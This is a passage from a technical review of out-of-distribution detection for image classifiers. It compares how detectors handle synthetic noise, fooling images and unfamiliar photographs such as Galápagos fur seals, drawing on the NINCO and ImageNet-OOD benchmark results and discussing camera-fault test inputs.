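Training on the images from one search gives little protection against another. Gupta and colleagues added a 1,001st class for fooling images and retrained each network's last layer on 10,000 examples. For ResNet-50, this cut the median confidence in the pixel search from 79.51% to 2.60%, but the other search, SPOOF, still reached 99.72% when its limit was raised to 150,000 queries. Retraining gave ViT-B/16 no protection from either search. This is a weak test of retraining in general, because the earlier layers stayed the same and so did the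 features they produce.

### What low confidence on random draws rules out

If a classifier rejects all of 10,000 random noise images, that is useful evidence that it would also reject such noise produced by accident by a faulty source. It does not show that the classifier would have low confidence on every possible noise image.

Random draws cover too little of the space of noise images to show how a classifier behaves on all of them. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with values scaled from 0 to 1, the chance that a new draw lies within 0.03 of a given noise image at every value is at most $0.06^{3072}$, or less than one in $10^{3700}$. Testing 10,000 images, or even certifying the area around each of them, therefore leaves almost all noise images unexamined. A search is designed to produce images whose statistics differ from those of random draws.

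A network's result on random noise still holds if a search finds other images that fool it. Shafaei and colleagues tested five ImageNet networks, including AlexNet, on one Gaussian noise image, and their confidences ranged from 5% to 32%. AlexNet's median confidence of 99.91% was on images that a search had improved over tens of thousands of queries, and random sampling would almost never produce such an image.

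The relevant test depends on who controls the input. For a camera that may break, tests on random noise and other simple faults are more relevant than a search. An online classifier that returns its probabilities and accepts many requests is exposed to searches like SPOOF, so testing it only on random noise is not enough to assess its security.

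## What a noise result says about other unfamiliar images

How well a detector rejects noise is not a reliable guide to how well it rejects unfamiliar photographs, or vice versa. In the NINCO study, the best detector for natural images rejects every synthetic test image, including all the uniform noise, but accepts almost every photograph of a Galápagos fur seal, an animal outside its 1,000 classes. Other detectors accept most noise images but do better than average on photographs.

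### A detector that rejects noise but accepts fur seals

NINCO's photographs cover 64 classes that ImageNet lacks, from cacti to staplers. Bitterwolf and colleagues calculate FPR95 for each class and average the results, so a class with 31 images counts as much as one with 176. A ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K has the lowest mean, 27.5%, with Mahalanobis distance as the score. The same network's mean is 51.9% with confidence as the score. The Mahalanobis detector also accepted no images in any of the 17 synthetic tests.

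The mean hides large differences between classes. The detector accepts at most 10% of the images in 29 of the 64 classes and more than half in 17. The table lists some of the hardest classes and the ImageNet class that the network often mistakes each one for.

| Input | Similar ImageNet class | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | Sea lion | 97.8% |
| Cat-faced spider | Barn spider | 91.0% |
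| Donut | Bagel | 84.0% |
| Chicken quesadilla | Burrito | 73.0% |
| Spaghetti bolognese | Carbonara | 68.7% |
| Uniform noise | None | 0.0% |

The figure for fur seals is 89 of 91 photographs. A fur seal probably has most of the features that the network uses to recognise sea lions, which would place it close to the sea lion class mean. Noise is not as close to any class mean, at least in this network.

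The photographs contain enough information to tell the animals apart. A vision transformer trained to label all the ImageNet-21K classes, which include "fur seal", labelled 92% of the photographs as fur seals and only 6% as sea lions. The network behind the detector had therefore probably also trained on photographs labelled "fur seal" before its developers adapted it to the 1,000 classes.

### How far the two rankings disagree

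The fur seal is a counterexample to a general rule, and with the pretrained ViT, noise results are not even a rough guide to which detectors do better on photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues tried eleven scores on this model. Ten of them pass all 17 synthetic tests, but their mean FPR95 on NINCO ranges from 27.5% to 62.7%. The eleventh, ViM, fails on white and grey images but has the third-lowest mean on photographs, 32.6%.

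The DeiT3-B transformer without pretraining shows a clearer reversal. In the table, "relative cosine" is the cosine score with a softmax applied to the similarities.

| Score | Synthetic tests failed, out of 17 | Mean FPR95 on NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0 | 87.6% |
| Maximum logit | 1 | 72.8% |
| Relative cosine | 1 | 56.9% |
| Confidence | 3 | 67.3% |
| ViM | 8 | 60.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 14 | 64.0% |
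| Relative Mahalanobis | 14 | 59.4% |

The energy score passes every synthetic test but accepts most of the photographs. Across the eleven scores, the rank correlation between the number of failed tests and mean FPR95 is −0.26, so scores that fail more tests tend to do slightly better on photographs. With so few scores, several of them closely related, this correlation is compatible with no relationship.

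The reversal also holds for uniform noise alone, which energy mostly rejects and relative Mahalanobis distance mostly accepts. The choice of threshold doesn't explain the difference on photographs, since AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold and its mean on NINCO is 0.666 for energy and 0.880 for relative Mahalanobis distance.

Relative Mahalanobis distance follows this pattern on many networks. It has a lower mean FPR95 on NINCO than confidence on 22 of the 26 networks, and it fails several synthetic tests on at least 21, so both are true of at least 17. A developer who dropped the score because of its noise results would often lose one of the better options for photographs. Even so, a detector that accepts 59.4% of unfamiliar photographs is hardly reliable.

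With the pretrained EfficientNetV2-M, Mahalanobis distance passes all 17 tests but accepts 62.9% of NINCO images, while confidence fails four tests but accepts fewer of the images, 50.7%.

A similar disagreement appears on small images. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) compared detectors for a CIFAR-10 network in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*. ODIN had the highest AUROC on MNIST digits, 0.952 compared with 0.926 for confidence, but on CIFAR-100 photographs it scored lower than confidence, 0.822 compared with 0.872. They attribute ODIN's weakness to its pixel changes, which tend to raise false confidence on near-OOD images but barely change the already high confidence on ID images.

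These comparisons are limited because each NINCO result comes from a single trained network, and DeiT3-B is an unusually clear case of the two rankings conflicting. They don't always conflict, since the cosine scores do fairly well on both kinds of test with many networks. Bitterwolf and colleagues also chose NINCO's classes to be varied and difficult, not to match the images a particular camera would take, so a mean of 27.5% does not estimate the error rate of a detector in use.

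### Trained objects in the natural test sets

A flawed test set can cause a poor result on photographs. Places is the worst case, with ImageNet objects in 59.5% of the sampled images. Some of this overlap comes from similar labels, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Other objects appear by chance, such as an aeroplane in a photograph labelled "sky".

Even a perfect detector would do badly on such a set. If it accepted 95% of images with ImageNet objects and rejected everything else, it would still accept some Places images, and its measured FPR95 would be about 57% (0.595 × 95%).

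Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect of contamination by removing the contaminated images and repeating the test with a vision transformer. In some cases, FPR95 fell by more than half. On the Species dataset, FPR95 improved by 33.2% for Mahalanobis distance and 25.6% for confidence, so contamination had also hidden part of the difference between the two scores. More than 85% of one strong detector's supposed errors on Species were photographs that did contain an ImageNet object.

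A weak network can even get a better score because of this fault. A ResNet-50 guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence for an image of a flying fox (a kind of bat) with oranges in the background. The benchmark counted this as a correct rejection, although oranges are an ImageNet class.

Uniform noise cannot have this fault, so a detector that accepts it is clearly wrong. This makes noise a useful check alongside a natural test set. It doesn't help interpret a high FPR95 on Places, however, because a detector that rejects all noise may still accept Places images, rightly or wrongly. Distinguishing the two cases requires a cleaned set of photographs.

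### Whether the scores measure unfamiliarity at all

Li and colleagues argue that better test sets won't solve the underlying problem. They object that confidence reflects doubt about which label fits, not doubt about whether any label fits, and the same objection applies to every score based on logits. Scores based on features instead measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images, which is not the same as whether the image comes from outside the trained classes.

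Detectors that rely on a network's features can fail because training may never have created the features they need. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and used dogs as OOD images. The network didn't have to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped heavily. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

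Larger networks have the same problem to a lesser degree. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet photographs from those of a known OOD set, which gave it information that no ordinary detector has. Even with features from a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on difficult new classes was more than 5 percentage points below perfect. They call this error irreducible, which may be too strong because a nonlinear score could detect differences that a linear classifier misses.

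Another experiment helps explain why success on noise doesn't transfer to fur seals. Selecting the most useful directions in feature space for each OOD set raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by over 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one OOD set often worked worse on another. So directions that separate noise from photographs very well may be useless for telling a fur seal from a sea lion.

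The point also follows from probability theory. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the density of ID images at $x$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ the density of OOD images. The best possible detector would rank images by the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

and reject those with the highest values. For uniform noise with values between 0 and 1, $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ equals 1 for every possible image, so the ranking depends only on how rare an image is among ID photographs. For fur seals, $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ is high for pictures of fur seals and close to zero elsewhere, which gives a completely different ranking. The ideal detector for noise therefore need not be a good detector for fur seals.

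The evidence on confidence is more mixed. ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes tend to have low confidence, although they are ID. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with images of new classes, scores based on logits had an AUROC of about 0.6. They also report that these scores do no better than chance on the "striped" images from Textures, a collection of patterned objects. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the striped images often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class.

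Adding an "unfamiliar" class during training helps only with images like the ones it contains. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A network trained with noise as the extra class would probably have the same limitation.

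### Rejecting likely errors instead

The best reply to Li and colleagues is that many users want the program to reject any image it would label wrongly, whether or not the image is unfamiliar. Researchers call this failure detection. On this view, low confidence in an ambiguous ImageNet photograph is useful if the network's label is wrong, and the program should accept a blurred photograph of a dog if the network still labels it as a dog.

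*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) provides a way to test both positions, with a dataset of 31,807 photographs from 637 new classes. The photographs all come from ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet, so they differ from ID images mainly in what they show. The researchers removed every class broader or narrower than an ImageNet class. They also removed all living things, because the hierarchy of biological names was unreliable, and then checked the remaining classes by hand.

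To test changes in image quality without new classes, the researchers used existing datasets such as ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted photographs, and ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. They tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives the average AUROC for five of the scores.

| Score | New classes against ordinary ImageNet photographs | New classes against ImageNet-R | Errors against correct labels |
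|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.798 | 0.480 | 0.869 |
| Maximum logit | 0.805 | 0.404 | 0.841 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.389 | 0.831 |
| ViM | 0.798 | 0.359 | 0.825 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.648 | 0.378 | 0.659 |

The middle column supports Li and colleagues. All nine scores were below 0.5, so the detector usually rated an artistic picture of a trained class as less familiar than a photograph of a new class. Newer detection scores were more sensitive to the change in style than confidence was. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, and the network still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence, which was higher than its confidence on 95.3% of the new-class images. But the photograph's ViM score, which had been higher than those of 99% of the new-class images, was now higher than those of only 61.6%.

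The last column, where both new-class images and mislabelled ImageNet photographs count as errors, supports the reply because confidence has the highest AUROC of the nine scores. The maximum logit is slightly better at detecting new classes but worse at detecting errors. Yang and colleagues traced this to the mislabelled ImageNet photographs, which the maximum logit ranks higher than confidence does. The two scores rank the new-class images almost identically.

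Failure detection is therefore a reasonable goal, and confidence is a reasonable score for it, but an AUROC of 0.869 still leaves many errors undetected. If the network labels a fur seal "sea lion", the label is wrong, so a detector that accepts the photograph fails under either goal. Noise has no correct label either, so a noise test cannot show which of the two goals a detector meets better.

Yang and colleagues also ran the scores on five untrained ResNet-50 networks, for which no image could be more familiar than another. The scores performed near chance on the new-class photographs, as expected, but they tended to rate blurred photographs as OOD and noisy ones as ID. Some response to noise can therefore come from the network's structure and the score alone. A tester can check for this by running the noise test on an untrained copy of the network. If the copy also separates noise from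 photographs, in either direction, the separation does not require any knowledge of the classes.

### Camera faults and damaged files

The practical reason to use synthetic tests is that cameras and software sometimes fail. Bitterwolf and colleagues don't measure how often faulty or covered cameras produce black, white or grey images, and they don't compare their synthetic images with images from cameras that have failed.

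Most faults don't produce anything close to uniform noise. Noise from a camera sensor in low light is usually much weaker, lies on top of a dark scene, and changes as the camera's software smooths and compresses the picture. Many damaged files don't open, so the program reports an error before the classifier runs. The most plausible source of nearly uniform noise is a program that reads compressed or encrypted data as raw pixel values.

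Other inputs are closer to common faults:

| Fault | Closer test input |
|---|---|
| Covered lens or lost signal | Black image |
| Extreme overexposure | White image |
| Image memory filled with a default value | Grey or another single colour |
| File cut off partway through | Photograph with its lower part replaced by one colour |
| Faulty sensor rows or columns | Photograph with stripes across it |
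| Very low light | Dark photograph with weak noise |
| Compressed or encrypted data read as pixels | Uniform noise |

With Mahalanobis distance, the pretrained ConvNeXt-B rejects nearly all uniform noise but accepts every black, white and grey image. A tester who relied on uniform noise would approve this detector, even though it would accept the black image from a camera with its lens covered.

A partly damaged photograph may still show a recognisable object. If it does, it is ID under the strict definition, and rejecting it may be a mistake. Li and colleagues point out that many users would prefer a classifier that handles noisy images to one that flags them. They found that outlier exposure lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on altered images of its own classes by over 10%. A developer who trains a network to reject noise should therefore also measure its accuracy on noisy photographs.

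Simple faults may not need a classifier-based detector. Before an image reaches the network, a program can recognise a black image from its pixel values, and uniform noise from the lack of correlation between neighbouring pixels. Such a check takes little computation, and retraining the classifier does not affect it. Synthetic tests of the detector are still useful because it can serve as a backup, especially for faults that the developers didn't foresee, but the test images should include the faults that the camera and software are likely to produce.
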